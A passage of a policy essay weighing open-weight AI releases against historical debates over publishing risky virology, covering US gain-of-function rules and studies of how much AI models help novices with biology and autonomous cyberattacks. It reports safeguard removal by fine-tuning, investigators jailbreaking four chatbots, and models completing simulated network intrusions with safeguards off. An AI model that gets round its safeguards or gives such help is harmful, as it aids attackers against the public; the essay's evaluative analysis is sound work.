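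Supporters of restriction can use this case to argue that journal review comes too late. By the time a journal receives a paper, the experiment is over and rumours of its success may already be public. A review meant to prevent the harm has to come before the experiment, and American policy has moved in that direction.

### The American rules in 2026

The US government controls risky biology mainly through its research grants. It issued a policy on dual-use research in March 2012, the day before the board reversed itself on the bird flu papers. It added rules for universities in 2014 and for potential pandemic viruses in 2017. A single policy issued in May 2024 was due to replace all of these a year later.

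In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that overtook the 2024 policy. NIH's *Implementation Update* withdrew the plans for carrying out that policy and announced that the agency would no longer accept applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. In June NIH ended its support for such projects in countries of concern and in foreign countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended it everywhere else, according to the notice reproduced by the University of Maine.

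The U.S. government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also do serious damage to society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible and recreating an extinct one. If such an outcome is only possible, an independent review body must first determine that the project falls outside the prohibition. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

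Wain-Hobson (2026), a long-standing critic of risky virology, welcomed the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. He reads it as barring experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's and the re-creation of the 1918 virus. If he is right, the US government will no longer pay for work whose results its own advisers cleared for publication in 2005 and 2012. This is the best evidence in the record for supporters of restriction.

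The policy has large gaps, though, and some of them favour the critics:

- It covers only research at institutions that take federal money, and the government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would need new legislation. The horsepox project was Canadian and had a private sponsor, so the prohibition would not have reached it.
- It gives no official the power to stop a paper. Journals "should consider" reviewing manuscripts on potentially dangerous gain-of-function work, and editors could choose stricter review than usual.
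- Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a country or institution of concern, even if scientists use software to design new forms of biological agents. An interagency group will monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

Under the government's definitions, research has the potential for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Experiments where the outcome is "technically possible, but highly unlikely" are excluded. Officials writing rules for some of the most feared experiments in biology therefore rejected the possibility version of the tail-risk argument, at least when judging what an experiment might produce. They did not put a number on the chance that a dangerous agent would then escape or be misused.

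The policy was not yet fully in force in November 2026. Harvard Medical School still listed it among future regulatory changes for researchers, with the gain-of-function projects that NIH had already flagged on hold until the agency issued its own requirements. NIH did publish rules that month on ordering synthetic DNA, which require its grant recipients, by July 2027, to buy from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. These rules apply the blocker principle, since they don't restrict published genomes but try to control the materials people would need to use them.

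### Accepting the conclusion

Some supporters of the tail-risk argument think scientists have published things they should have withheld, and want more caution about both papers and model weights.

The clearest exchange concerns smallpox. In a 2024 essay on AI risk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asked whether it would be best to share the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, and suggested that anyone who found the answer obvious should think twice about publishing the weights of very advanced AI. A critic in an online discussion pointed out that NIH does share such sequences, including the smallpox genome. The critic argued that opponents of open release must therefore show either that NIH is wrong or that some AI models are more dangerous to share than the smallpox genome. A supporter of restriction replied that NIH is wrong and that publishing so much information on viruses and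 biological weapons was a dangerous mistake, but conceded that most scientists disagreed.

The reply is consistent, but it makes Bengio's analogy harder to use. His question was meant to draw on an intuition that everybody shares, but the publication of the smallpox genome shows that the relevant institutions acted on the opposite one. Someone who says the institutions were wrong has to win an argument about virology before the analogy can support any conclusion about AI. Even winning it would not settle the question about AI, because a model has different benefits and a different Δp.

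This view has some historical support. When scientists published the smallpox genome in the early 1990s, one purpose was to preserve knowledge of the virus so that governments could destroy the remaining stocks. Nobody could then have built a virus of that size from its sequence. The horsepox paper showed that this had become possible. Publication is permanent, and the people who judged the risk in the 1990s could not account for tools that did not yet exist.

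In another discussion, the same supporter of restriction argued that dangerous facts are scattered across thousands of papers that hardly anyone has the time and skill to read, so each paper may be fairly harmless until an AI model can put the facts together. Warren had reasoned in much the same way about Morland's article. If this is right, decades of publication are partly to blame for the danger, and restricting the model is a way of making up for them. The supporter wanted no stronger open-weight models for about ten years, or until a solid monitoring system exists.

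In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) discuss the risks of spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone to cause it. They argue that biosecurity rules grew up around controlling materials and are poorly suited to controlling knowledge. Their examples are the H5N1 papers, a 2001 experiment that unexpectedly made a mouse virus more lethal, and a new type of botulinum toxin.

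Their remedy is much narrower than general secrecy. Scientists should try to foresee hazards before starting work, ask how much a finding would help people with good and bad intentions, and disclose it in the way that most disadvantages those with bad intentions. A textbook easily passes this test and a recipe for a new pathogen fails it, so someone can accept that some publications were mistakes without condemning libraries.

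### The case for publishing anyway

Opponents of restriction argue that open publication makes people safer. When the board asked for redactions in 2011, the virologist Vincent Racaniello objected that unknown scientists with a fresh view often do the best experiments (quoted in Zimmer 2011, *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*). A list of approved readers excludes those scientists, and because nobody can identify them in advance, the loss is easy to overlook when estimating B.

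The botulinum case supports the objection. The scientists who reported the new toxin in 2013 withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no existing treatment worked against it. Later tests by others found that a standard antitoxin worked. Secrecy protected the public from a smaller danger than the discoverers thought, and made their mistake harder for other laboratories to catch. COVID-19 is the best-known example of openness helping defence. Scientists in China published the virus's genome in January 2020, and vaccine developers had designs within days. Public genomes also help companies that sell synthetic DNA recognise orders for parts of dangerous viruses.

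The American Society for Microbiology raised the same concern about the 2026 policy, warning that its broad categories would impede the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, wanted investment in safer laboratories instead of a prohibition. His proposal keeps the benefit of the research and tries to lower Δp, which works for a laboratory because an inspector can visit it.

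These arguments are strongest where defenders can act on what they learn. A published genome can lead to a vaccine within a year or so, but a country that learned its neighbour could build a hydrogen bomb had no comparable defence. The evidence that secrecy fails is also less general than it looks, because secrets that are kept do not become famous cases. Other weapons designs and hazardous findings may have stayed secret, and outsiders would not know how many.

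### Which side the record supports

The findings were published in all four disputed cases. In three of them, the only time a court or government blocked publication was when the Dutch government delayed one bird flu paper. Biologists and officials have treated openness as the default even for pandemic viruses. This supports critics who expect a specific reason for any restriction.

The record gives less support to the claim that restricting publication is absurd. Officials and editors seriously considered restriction each time, and those who chose to publish did so after weighing the particular paper. Outside nuclear weapons design, where the Atomic Energy Act covers a whole category of information, American attempts to restrict unclassified science have been rare and have concerned specific findings. No government shut down virology or banned papers on influenza. Even the 2026 prohibition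 withholds funding from a class of experiments and does not affect most research on the same viruses.

A proposal to hold back one model after tests show that it would help a novice make a biological weapon is therefore much like the advice of December 2011. A ban on all open-weight models would be more like a ban on publishing in virology, and has no precedent in these cases. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the board could ask for a few pages to be cut from a paper and leave the rest useful, while a developer cannot remove a dangerous skill from finished weights as precisely. The developer can, however, try to keep the relevant data out of training.

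## How much AI adds to books and search engines

Someone who wants to restrict a model without also restricting textbooks and search engines can argue that the model helps an attacker far more. Experiments can test this claim. Researchers have been running experiments on how much models help attackers since 2023, but the first ones did not compare the models with textbooks and search engines.

### A tutor compared with a book

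A textbook gives every reader the same pages, and the reader has to find the right one, understand it, and work out alone why an experiment went wrong. A language model can do much of this work. It can explain a step again in simpler terms, use a photograph of the result to suggest what caused a failure, and change its advice after each attempt. On this view, the model adds teaching, even if libraries already hold most of the facts.

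1a3orn criticised a 2023 study of pandemic agents. The researchers said in an online discussion that they worried about a future model that could lead an unskilled person through the work without that person needing to understand it. They also expected more people to try, because a few hours of conversation with a model might convince someone that biology was a workable route to mass harm.

The formula Δp ≈ n × m × (k₁ − k₀) lets a release change only attackers' knowledge, k. If the tutor claim is right, a release also raises the number of groups that try, n, and their chance of clearing the other hurdles, m, since a good tutor helps at the laboratory bench too. With 0 for the world without the release and 1 for the world with it,

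Δp ≈ n₁ × k₁ × m₁ − n₀ × k₀ × m₀

Doubling each of the three factors would make the yearly chance of catastrophe eight times as high, so modest help with several factors can matter more than great help with one.

Critics answer that a model barely changes m. Keeping cells alive and judging by eye whether an experiment is going well are hard to learn from text. One critic of the 2023 study said that even scrambling eggs takes practice. An attacker also still needs materials and equipment.

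In the same discussion, the critic and a supporter of restriction disagreed about Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and willing members. It released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoping to kill thousands, and killed 13 people. Its biological weapons programme failed altogether. The critic took this as proof that instructions are not enough. The supporter took it as proof that most terrorists are not very competent, so better-organised information could help them a great deal. The case can't settle the disagreement, because nobody knows what the cult would have done with an expert to consult.

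### Studies with no web comparison

In a 2023 study, Gopal and colleagues ran a hackathon in which participants pretended to have malicious aims and tried to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The participants used two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The ordinary version usually refused to help, but a version that the researchers had fine-tuned to remove its safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information.

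The study is good evidence that safeguards can be removed, which few people dispute, but it is no evidence of uplift, because no group worked with a search engine alone. When participants failed to get a key fact, the researchers questioned the model directly to see whether it could supply it, which measures what the model can produce for someone who already knows what to ask.

Suppose eight out of ten people succeed at a task with a model's help. If seven out of ten succeed with the web alone, the model has added little, but if only one does, it has added a lot. We can't tell these cases apart from a demonstration with the model alone, so measuring uplift requires a control group with internet access, which applies the substitution principle.

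One of the researchers conceded most of this in the discussion, writing that the paper's central claim was not that current open models helped would-be attackers more than search engines or print. The researcher thought the models probably did help more, but was quite uncertain how that help weighed against the details they invented, and agreed that a controlled study could settle the question.

A US government audit had the same omission three years later. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on two scenarios, one involving explosives and the other the electricity grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators got past the safeguards of all four in less than 12 hours of testing each. They then assembled plans that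 the GAO judged largely viable, using some outside sources and their own experience.

IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over ordinary searching. The watchdog agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring a speed advantage was outside its scope. Its result still helps set the baseline for judging open release, because it shows how much help attackers can already get from closed models.

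### The early comparisons

The two studies from early 2024 that Kapoor and colleagues relied on did compare models with the web. At RAND, an American research institute, Mouton and colleagues had 36 people, from novices to experts, write plans for a biological attack. Access to one model slightly lowered the plans' scores and access to another slightly raised them, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models' refusals also hindered participants, so the study is a poor guide to open-weight models whose refusals a user has removed.

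OpenAI tested a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards by giving written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and by 0.25 for the students, compared with the web alone. These gains weren't statistically significant either. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old. Critics of the tail-risk argument often cited the studies as showing no uplift, but they showed only that any uplift was too small for studies of that size to detect.

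### Large gains at the keyboard

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, asks about practical laboratory problems that come up in virus research. The best model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it, even on questions from the experts' own fields. The test compares models with experts, however, and a novice using a model may not be able to draw out or recognise the good answer.

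In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no biological laboratory experience difficult computer-based tasks from eight sets, some lasting up to 13 hours. Some participants could use only the web, while others could also use several leading models from mid-2025. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, switching between the two conditions. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, mostly did one programming task each.

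Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy rose a little more than threefold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% with the web, while experts without models scored 22.2%. These results are the best evidence so far that a model gives beginners something a search engine doesn't.

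There are reasons to read this study cautiously. Novices with models still got about five in six answers wrong, and when they reported complete certainty, they were right less than half the time. The written results also rest on only ten people, though each answered many questions. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so either the novices were poor at getting help or people with more practice would gain more.

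On one long virology task, novices scored 58.2% with the web alone and 53.4% with models, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models didn't help because they had given everybody the key scientific paper, so nobody needed to search for it. If so, part of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right source, and a well-chosen book would have provided that part. The task is weak evidence, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

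Other results from the same experiment favour the tutor claim. Answers written with models were about 37 percentage points more likely to contain a major correction, but showed no clear change in how much independent research or explanation they contained. This pattern would be expected if the main benefit came from catching mistakes. However, the estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from 6 to 67 points, and it relies on AI systems to classify the answers. Only 12% of participants thought that finding errors was the most useful kind of help.

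### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial so far of whether such gains carry over to laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the web alone. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers, were off.

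Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a virus not known to cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out themselves which supplies they needed. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

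The researchers decided in advance to judge the models by how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the web alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter, making no difference, or more than doubling it.

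The interval is so wide because only nine of the 153 participants succeeded. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of some benefit was about 85%. They did this analysis after seeing how low the completion rates were, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial. The interval includes no effect, but it makes a fivefold improvement look very unlikely for these models and users, as does the original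 endpoint alone.

Smaller signs also favour the models. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the group with models succeeded about six days earlier. Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes with some confidence in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that there was no large effect, and reports signs of a modest one. That is a fair reading, and it would be an overstatement to say that the trial found either no uplift or 1.4 times uplift.

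A task ratio also does not directly measure Δp. For illustration, if novices with the web had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, models that multiplied that chance by 1.42 would add about 1 in 24,000, and models that multiplied it by 2.62 would add about 1 in 6,200. A multiplier of 0.74 would slightly lower the chance. But the chance of a catastrophe need not rise in proportion to success at laboratory tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

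The trial could understate the danger for several reasons. Participants had four hours of training in using models, could not study at home, and used models that are now more than a year old. About 40% of those with models never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues say their results should not be used as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models.

Other features make the absolute success rates too high. The participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials or join the steps into one project, and the researchers had simplified some tasks. The difficulties left out of the study would stop some attackers in both groups, so they lower the chance of a catastrophe without necessarily changing the ratio between the groups' success rates.

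In a smaller trial, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory on a simpler task with bacteria. They saw some improvement with AI models, but again it was not statistically significant.

### What stopped the novices

The low success rates seem at first to confirm that hands-on skill is the real obstacle, and some of the participants' reports support this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching someone do a delicate task teaches more than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models lost some confidence in them, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

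A later look at the conversations complicates this explanation. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, re-examined one core task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before assembling them by hand. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people with models as making the right choice, but that many of them had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and a method that could work, and 12 of them finished the task.

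The success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 out of 29), compared with the 21% implied by the earlier count. The higher figure is an upper estimate, because the people who chose badly might also have been worse at the bench. Still, much of the failure happened at a stage where a better adviser could have helped. In many cases the models had given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

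That suggests a newer model would give more uplift, but correct advice in a replayed conversation doesn't show that a novice would follow it successfully. When Rodriguez and colleagues published in November 2026, they still described laboratory trials with newer models as future work. SecureBio also has a stake, since its staff helped write the Virology Capabilities Test and run the study of novices at computers.

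Some SecureBio scientists go further and argue that inexperience was never much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak object to using "tacit knowledge", meaning know-how that is hard to write down, as one label for very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without, but needs months or years to learn to adapt a procedure and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They claim that the simplest path to misuse needs only the basic skills.

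Their evidence is that many people acquire these skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer living systems. But most of those students had teachers, working equipment and classmates. The trial tested people without teachers. More than half of the web-only group learned to keep cells alive, far more than the researchers expected, but only about one in 15 completed the whole core sequence.

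If basic skills are easy to learn and the facts are on the web, as the argument holds, the most likely reason biological attacks are so rare is that few people try. In the formula, m is high but n₀ is low. A published model could then do the most harm by encouraging people to attempt an attack, a consequence the argument's supporters may not want. None of the trials measured this effect, because their participants were all recruited and told what to do.

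### Trained users and new weapons

Uplift studies usually test novices, but people with training may gain more. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts improved more than students, and later results from Anthropic point in the same direction. In a 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates did almost twice as well on a written virology task with the model as with the web alone. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, the document that reports its safety tests, describes another trial, in which PhD-level biologists with models earned 64% of the available marks, against 37% for those with the web. The difference was statistically significant, but the assessors judged that even the best plan was not fully viable.

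Trained people already have much of the hands-on skill that novices lack, so a better plan helps them more. But there are far fewer of them, and most have strong reasons not to attack anyone. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of how much models help trained people. Anthropic sells the model and ran both of its trials itself, and outsiders cannot check the details. Commercial interest hardly explains a result that makes the company's product look more dangerous, though.

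Uplift may also depend on whether the weapon is known or new. Much of the relevant science on a known agent is in print, so a web search can provide much of what a model would. There is nothing to look up for a new agent, so a model that could supply the missing ideas would add something that books and search engines can't.

The little evidence so far is not alarming. Esvelt (2025) asked trained biologists to predict the consequences of a hypothetical type of organism that they had not studied. Those with access to AI models did slightly worse than those without, because the models invented details that misled them, although the difference was not significant. The plans in Anthropic's 2026 study also fell short. But these are only two results, and models are improving quickly.

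The argument is about open-weight models, whose developers have generally published less. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 in 2025 mentioned a trial with novices but gave no results. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released with a large open-weight model in November, includes results from the Virology Capabilities Test and warns that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. The report also says that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but that figure is for the model before anyone fine-tunes it.

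### Whether the difference is large enough

The computer-based and laboratory results are compatible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater for analysis on a computer than for physical work. It also reports that frontier models can now accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. That finding concerns the quality of the guidance and leaves open how many novices could follow it.

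The laboratory trial comes close to directly testing the threshold version of the argument, whose example was a model that could take a non-expert most of the way to a biological weapon. About 95% of the participants who had models failed to complete even a simplified stand-in for part of that work, although they did not have to pay for the laboratory. The models included Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic had been unable to rule out that it could give such help. On this evidence, the mid-2025 models did not have the capability. If open-weight models follow closed ones by about four months, models of that strength have been available for download since late 2025, and the trial gives little reason to regret publishing them.

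Nobody can extend that verdict to the models of late 2026. Models now give better advice, and the trial's main weakness was its small number of successes, so it could have missed a real effect, which newer models would enlarge. Repeating the trial is affordable. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation with a researcher among the trial's senior authors, puts its cost at $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million it gives for one of the leading written biology benchmarks. Time is the greater difficulty. The work took four people more than a year, and the results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the experiment ended. By then open-weight models had probably caught up with the ones in the trial. A developer who wants laboratory evidence before publishing weights would have to wait for it, and a competitor might release its own weights in the meantime.

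Critics who invoke search engines can also point out that no one ran a trial in the 1990s comparing novices who had a search engine with novices who had only books. The existing trials compare AI models with the web, but the claim that AI differs in scale from earlier technology requires comparing that gain with the web's gain over printed books. The web might have multiplied a beginner's success by more than 1.4, in which case AI's gain would be no larger than the web's, at least in the laboratory. The threefold gain on computer tasks looks bigger, but there is no measurement of the web's effect to compare it with.

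This gap weakens the reply to the charge more than it weakens the expected-harm version of the argument, which weighs a release's risk against its own benefits. The baseline for that calculation includes closed models as well as the web, and 89.6% of the participants with models in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. The most useful comparison for deciding whether to publish weights is between an open-weight model without safeguards and a closed model with them, but none of the trials made it. The result would depend partly on how often companies notice suspicious users and cut them off. In the government audit, one of the four companies suspended an investigator's account, after the testing had ended.

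## What AI's generality changes

Nobody measured how much the web helped beginners in the 1990s, so it is hard to say whether AI helps attackers more than earlier technology did. Supporters of the tail-risk argument can also answer the charge without this comparison, by pointing to AI's generality. A textbook covers one subject, and a search engine points to pages that other people wrote. A single model can help with every step of a plan in any field, combine findings from several fields, and increasingly do the work itself.

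### From informing to acting

*Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse*, a 2023 paper that 1a3orn examined in *Propaganda or Science*, argued that, unlike search engines, language models can draw on many sources at once and fit the explanation to what the user already knows. It left open how much better models were than search engines at teaching dangerous subjects.

A commenter on 1a3orn's essay gave an example from programming. Someone who wants a web application can spend hours learning to build one, or can ask a chatbot to build it and get the application without learning how. An attacker who could get finished work this way would need less skill, so the obstacles that stop unskilled people would matter less.

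Network attacks are the clearest test, because the whole job happens on computers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack without help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

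AISI then built a harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never got through it, but two later OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded whenever a run finished, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12, and that AISI had not expected any public model to solve the network in 2026.

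Nobody was defending either network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a configuration error in the harder test also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But the models could have done better with a larger budget or a human guiding them.

All the models that completed these attacks were closed. AISI ran the OpenAI models on the harder network with their cyber safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a model with published weights, so the test conditions resemble open release more than a paid account. In July, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested, stalled partway through the 32-step attack, getting about as far as a closed model from November 2025.

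AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so a similar lag would put an open-weight equivalent between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also expects open-weight models to gain the ability during 2027, according to Diario TI. But AISI cautioned that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps.

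### What AI shares with paper and computers

Critics answer that paper, electricity and computers are general too. People use paper at every stage of a project and combine scattered findings in notebooks. Computers can also act on their own, and self-spreading programs have attacked other machines since the 1980s by following steps that programmers wrote in advance. The models in AISI's harder test had to find their own way through an unfamiliar network, which is a large advance on those programs. Even so, banning home computers in 1985 would have been a mistake, although a warning that computers would one day carry out attacks by themselves would have been correct.

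Generality multiplies benefits as well as harms. Suppose the activities that a technology speeds up produce benefits worth V a year and expected harm worth H. If the technology multiplies both by g, the world gains

(g − 1) × (V − H)

which is positive whenever the benefits were already larger than the harm. 1a3orn reasoned in much this way, expecting language models to speed up laboratory work in the generic way that a spreadsheet does. Making all laboratory work 40% faster, including that of terrorists, seemed to 1a3orn a reasonably good thing overall.

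Supporters of restriction stress that modest help at every step of making a weapon multiplies. They are right, but the same model would also multiply the chances of a new medicine, which has to get through several stages too. One of the researchers on the 2023 pandemic-agent study used this link to challenge critics who doubted that models would help make weapons, asking whether they would also bet that models would have almost no effect on pharmaceutical research.

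Generality also makes harmful requests look like ordinary ones. 1a3orn claimed that an attacker could ask more than 80% of the relevant laboratory questions innocently, so a closed model would answer them too. If so, generality increases the danger from AI as a whole but reduces the marginal risk of publishing weights. This argument is weaker when the model carries out the attack itself, because a network attack that runs for hours gives a closed model's developer much more to notice than a single question about a laboratory technique does. The attacker may still claim to be testing the network for its owner.

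Another participant doubted that general models were the main danger in biology. On this view, a catastrophic attack would probably need a new virus, designed with specialised programs that governments could restrict without touching language models. But general models may help people use such programs who could not do so alone. One interviewee in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* expects people to send biology questions to AI agents, which will run a set of specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. Most of those tools are already open and have no guardrails, so restricting future tools would leave them available.

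### Two tests for a general technology

The comments on 1a3orn's essay contain two rival comparisons. One is whether AI helps weapon-makers more than people in general, and the other is whether it helps attack more than defence. The two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

Suppose a model makes everyone's desk work 1.4 times as fast, but vaccine developers spend most of their time waiting for trials and factories. The model passes the weapon-maker test because it favours nobody in particular, and it may fail the attack-defence test. A model that specialises in finding software flaws is far more useful to a hacker than to a nurse or an accountant, so it fails the weapon-maker test. But it passes the attack-defence test if software companies use it to repair their products before anyone attacks them.

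The attack-defence test is closer to the inequality Δp × L > B, but it still does not settle whether to publish, because the benefits of a model that slightly favours attackers could exceed its expected harm.

### Why equal speed-ups need not cancel

1a3orn's 40% example shows where the attack-defence test can go wrong for a technology that helps everyone equally. Suppose a vaccine takes 300 days to develop and deliver, and AI can speed up only 100 of those days, such as the time spent on design and analysis. The other 200 go on clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution. A 1.4-fold speed-up shortens the 100 days to about 71, so the vaccine arrives after about 271 days, 29 days sooner.

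Now suppose an attacker can speed up every step by the same factor. The attacker finishes in 71% of the original time, while the defenders still need 90% of theirs. An attacker who keeps trying can make 1.4 times as many attempts a year. If the harm from each successful attack is proportional to the wait for a vaccine, the expected harm each year changes by a factor of

1.4 × (271 / 300) ≈ 1.27

so it rises by about 27%, although the model gave both sides the same help.

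To cancel the attacker's gain, the vaccine would have to arrive in about 214 days, so the defenders would need to finish their 100 days of flexible work in 14, a sevenfold speed-up. If the attacker became 1.5 times as fast, the target would be 200 days, and the defenders could not finish sooner than that even if AI did all the flexible work instantly.

The result depends on every step of the attack speeding up. Attackers in biology also wait for deliveries and for cells to grow. If AI could speed up only a third of their work, as with the vaccine, the two effects would cancel exactly. Real outbreaks don't grow in a straight line, so a vaccine that arrives 29 days sooner could prevent much of the harm or almost none of it. Some defences, such as better ventilation or stockpiled masks, are in place before the attack, so they don't depend on defenders being faster than attackers.

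### Who gains more

The signatories of the open-weights letter that Microsoft published claimed that open models "broaden defensive capability". In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei gave biology as a counterexample. He worried that capable models might quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

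These claims could both be true, because the signatories were discussing cyberattacks and Amodei was discussing disease. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, while a vaccine has to be made, tested and given to people one at a time.

There is evidence for both sides in cyber, but little that compares them. AISI noted in May that defenders had reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, treats the risks to critical infrastructure as credible but manageable, largely through the use of AI for defence. The Forum's members sell the models in question, so they have a stake in that conclusion.

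In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department have all recently suffered AI-assisted attacks. The use of AI in an attack does not show that the attack would have failed without it, or that the attackers used open-weight models.

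Software defence also has slow steps, like the vaccine's 200 days. Someone has to install each patch, and some old systems in energy and other essential services are hard to patch at all. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports the NCSC's finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Better tools for finding new flaws do little about those. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh recommended that organisations deal with vulnerabilities in exposed systems within hours instead of days. He thought the tools and standards needed already existed and that only the urgency was new. He also warned against taking AISI's December results as evidence that a model could evade a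 capable security team.

Defenders also do not have to wait for open weights. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. This weakens the signatories' case for publishing the strongest models immediately, but it helps only defenders whom closed developers accept as customers and whose requests the models do not refuse. Hugging Face had trouble with refusals in July, so this limit matters in practice.

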